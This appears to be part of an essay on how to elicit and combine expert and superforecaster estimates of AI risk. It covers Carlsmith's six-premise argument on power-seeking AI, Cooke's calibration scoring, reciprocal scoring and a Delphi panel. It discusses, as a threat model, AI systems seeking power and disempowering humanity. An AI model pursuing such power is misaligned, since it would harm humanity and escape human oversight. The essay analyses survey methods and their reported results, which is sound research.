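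The weakness is that the result now depends on the evaluators. If they had given the same reasoning a weight of 10%, the combined estimate would have been 10.8%. For AI, people who know enough to evaluate the arguments have often taken a side already. An organiser could draw up a long list of technically competent people and let each camp strike some names. That would remove the most obvious partisans, but also well-informed people who had annoyed either camp.

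Letting the same person argue for a model and then evaluate it later the same day would also be unwise, because Spamann's law students quickly became biased towards their assigned side.

A National Research Council panel that reviewed the guidelines called the full procedure costly and expected people to use it almost exclusively for major critical facilities. Strong earthquakes at any one site are also too rare to show whether the procedure has made estimates more accurate. The procedure's main advantage is that it leaves a record of who argued for what and how the evaluators responded.

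### Superforecasters as judges

In 2022 and 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment tried something similar with an argument about AI. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a report on whether AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 for superforecasters to review the report and make their own predictions.

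*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) compares the superforecasters' estimates with Carlsmith's own. Open Philanthropy also asked philosophers, AI safety researchers and others to review the original report, and twelve of them allowed it to publish their estimates. The table shows the medians. A few of the twelve skipped some premises.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters |
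|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build a version that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 25% |
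| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| All six premises are true | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The superforecasters rated the first three premises at least as likely as the reviewers did. Like the camps in the adversarial collaboration, the two groups disagreed mainly about the consequences: how much damage such systems would do, whether people could stop them, and how bad the result would be. Splitting an argument into premises is useful even if nobody changes their mind, because it shows which premises need more evidence.

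The final premise is partly a moral question, which is one of Carlsmith's reasons for not simply adopting the superforecasters' estimate. Skill at predicting elections or epidemics doesn't obviously help someone decide whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe. One of the reviewers' objections was that the AI systems' values might be better than ours.

The gap depends on how one combines the answers. The overall estimates of 3% and 1% differ by a factor of three, but multiplying each group's six medians gives about 9% for the reviewers and 0.2% for the superforecasters, a factor of more than 40. Individuals were also inconsistent. One superforecaster's six answers multiply to about 0.007%, but they put the overall risk at 5%, perhaps because it is hard to keep assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

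Two of the most worried reviewers also suspected that splitting an argument into many steps pushes people towards low numbers. The superforecasters' other answers are compatible with this. They gave a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. These imply a risk of at least 2.4%, more than twice their answer to the six-premise question, though over a much longer period.

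The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). The mean was about 17%, and the two highest estimates contributed 12 of those percentage points.

Because the individual answers are public, we can also check whether the superforecasters gave low estimates simply because they knew little about AI. Ten of the 21 who reviewed the report were listed as AI experts, and their median was about 0.15%. It was about 0.35% among the non-experts who gave a definite number. These groups are too small to establish a difference, but they give no sign that the superforecasters with more knowledge of AI were more worried. (These are answers from September 2022, when everyone worked alone. The median for all of them was then 0.3%. The later figure of 1% came after they had discussed the questions and other superforecasters had joined,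 so we can't tell how much of the increase was due to the discussion.)

Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little. He had not found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, he doubted how far their record extends to questions about 2070, and he had expected them to give lower numbers than he did. But he accepted that he should change it somewhat, because he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him.

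Suppose a specialist who puts the risk at 5% thinks there is an 80% chance that the superforecasters' estimate will be lower than his, and would raise his own to 8% if it wasn't. For his expected estimate to remain 5%, he must drop to 4.25% if theirs is lower. Someone who correctly predicts that outsiders will disagree learns little from their disagreement, which limits how much outside judges can influence the people they judge.

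Carlsmith also points out, in the superforecasters' favour, that much of the dispute is about how much weight to give each consideration, and that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they do it. If so, their estimates deserve more trust than their written reviews suggest, but readers have no way to check.

### Testing specialists on questions with known answers

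An organiser can test the specialists and give more weight to those who do well, rather than look for neutral judges. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a procedure for this called the classical model. Each expert estimates several quantities that the organiser knows and the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

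These three values create four intervals. If the expert's uncertainty is accurate, the truth should fall in them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call those expected shares p, the expert's actual shares s, and the number of questions N. The model calculates

D = 2N × the sum of s·ln(s/p) over the four intervals

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly through bad luck. The table shows two experts who each answered ten questions.

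| Number of true answers in each interval | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 4, 2, 2, 2 | 15.7 | 0.001 |

The second expert was too confident and tended to guess too high. Six of the ten true answers fell outside their 90% ranges. An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores how informative the ranges are. It multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and can give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a threshold. The gap in calibration is so large that the second expert would normally have almost no influence.

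Weighting respondents by their accuracy on questions with known answers suits a field full of advocates, because the organiser doesn't need to decide who is biased. An advocate who always overestimates or always underestimates the number of accidents will get less weight.

But the scores depend heavily on luck. Perfectly calibrated people get scores spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If two of them take the test, there is about a 10% chance that one will score at least ten times as high as the other. Asking more questions makes it easier to detect people who are badly calibrated, but it doesn't remove the effect of luck on the scores of people who are well calibrated.

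Researchers check the weights by cross-validation, calculating them from some of the test questions and seeing whether the weighted panel does better than a simple average on the rest. Success would show that the skill carries over to similar questions, as other evidence suggests it often does. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), 17 superforecasters chosen for their past accuracy beat hundreds of ordinary participants on ten new questions about matters such as the weather and COVID-19. The superforecasters were also paid more and spent a median of more than two hours on the survey, compared with about 40 minutes for the others, so effort may explain part of their lead.

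Cooke's test uses quantities with known values, which are very different from the probability of a catastrophe. Ten questions give some evidence of how well an expert judges events they consider 5% likely, but almost none for events they consider 0.1% likely. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of long-range risk, so weighting by accuracy would probably not have changed those estimates much. A test like Cooke's is better at identifying people who are careless with numbers than at settling a dispute between two competent camps.

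### Paying people to predict each other

That experiment was designed mainly to test reciprocal scoring, a method for questions whose answers will never be known or will come too late. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast.

The idea is that people who expect the other team to research the question carefully should do the same. Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same answer to a question about deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each shared answer is stable, because anyone who departs from it loses the prize. But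 if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect that doing the same would lead them to her answer, their best choice is to do the modelling too.

In the experiment, 1,284 online participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first could win $100 prizes for accuracy, the second could win them for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a prize draw in which accuracy didn't matter. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group's. On a measure that used participants' whole ranges, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

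This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But the questions concerned events less than a month away, and the superforecasters had no strong reason to be biased about them. The experiment can't show what happens when a whole panel shares a mistake.

The mathematical model behind the method shows how that could go wrong. A forecaster who reports f cares both about the truth, θ, and about the average of the other forecasts, f̄. Apart from the cost of her effort, her payoff is

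−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)²

Let α be how much a respondent cares about being right and π the size of the prize. Her best report is an average of what she believes and what she expects others to say, weighted by α and π. Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's information is unbiased, so in their model she expects the others to be right on average and reports her honest belief.

Suppose instead that she discovers an error that has made everyone else's forecasts too high by an amount b. She will now lower her own report by only

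b × α / (α + π)

If a forecaster knows the consensus is wrong but cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, she corrects a tenth of the error. A bigger prize encourages more effort but also makes her less willing to depart from the consensus. If nobody has noticed the error, all the forecasters will repeat it and collect their prizes.

Karger and colleagues recognise that private information is a problem and suggest large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But one person's discovery won't move the team's median unless that person persuades many of the others.

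They also used the method on a real problem in the summer of 2020, when two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies for 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median forecast for deaths in 2020, with no change of policy, was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. Their forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The actual number for 2020 was still within the forecasters' stated range, and a ranking can be right when the totals are wrong. However, agreement between teams that read the same studies and news is only weak evidence that either is right.

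Afterwards, 12 of the 19 people who completed a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using reciprocal scoring for existential risks, which means rewarding people for predicting other people's forecasts. This would supplement scoring on questions that do have answers. The difficulty is deciding whose forecasts people should predict. Anyone paid to predict what superforecasters say about extinction from AI will aim below 1%, and anyone paid to predict AI specialists will aim for several percent. The superforecasters in the nuclear survey could predict the specialists' median well without adopting it. When two groups openly disagree, reciprocal scoring reproduces the answer of whichever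 group the organiser chose as the target.

Asking specialists to predict each other's answers can help show how well each camp understands the other. An advocate who greatly overestimates how worried other specialists are may have been talking mostly to allies, and an organiser could take this into account when choosing evaluators.

### A panel of specialists only

Some organisers choose specialists and accept the risk of bias. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

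For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. This threshold is much lower than extinction, and the experts may have had different disasters in mind.

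Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought general forecasters lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They concede that specialists may be less well calibrated, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They also asked respondents to rate only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most.

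These concessions matter because of how the researchers recruited participants. They wrote to experts they had identified, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a form on which people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the direct invitations and the nominations by colleagues. In those two groups, 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. There is no response rate for the remaining participants, who number about 109 and make up 40% of the panel.

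If self-selection raised every estimate by a similar amount, the ranking of the risks could still be right. Ranking them was the main aim, so choosing specialists was reasonable. The percentages are less reliable. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. But that is the difference between 10% and 1%, and they argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable.

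Readers also can't add up the results. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same events would set off all of them, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask for this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

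### What should the organisers disclose?

Organisers still have to choose people under any of these procedures, so readers need to know how they chose. A report should describe the sampling frame and every route by which people joined, with the number who joined by each. If Saeri and colleagues had also given separate results for people who nominated themselves and people they invited, readers could have seen whether the volunteers were more worried.

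The response rate should cover each group separately, because a single figure can hide large differences. Müller and Bostrom published each group's response rate along with its estimates, which is why it was possible to recalculate their average with each group weighted by the number of people invited. (The checks on people who don't respond, described earlier, are worth reporting too.)

Respondents' stakes are harder to disclose. The core team of the Delphi study declared no competing interests and named its funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but had no influence on the data or analysis. The team also said some panellists may hold positions in organisations with an interest in AI. Readers would learn more from knowing how many respondents worked for AI companies, held shares in them, received grants for safety research or had campaigned publicly for or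 against regulation. Surveyors should collect this information after the estimates, since asking beforehand might remind people which side they are on.

Detailed information about respondents' stakes can identify them, especially in a small field. Five people in Bensinger's survey named MIRI as their employer, and a table that also gave their seniority and country might have identified them all. Broad categories are safer, and organisers can merge any that contain only a few people.

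Finally, the report should give the exact question, each group's results before combining them, and the rule used to combine them. Publishing every individual estimate is better still, if respondents agree to it. With the spreadsheet from the Carlsmith exercise, anyone can recalculate the medians, find the respondents whose answers contradict each other, and see that the mean falls from about 17% to 6% without the two most worried reviewers.
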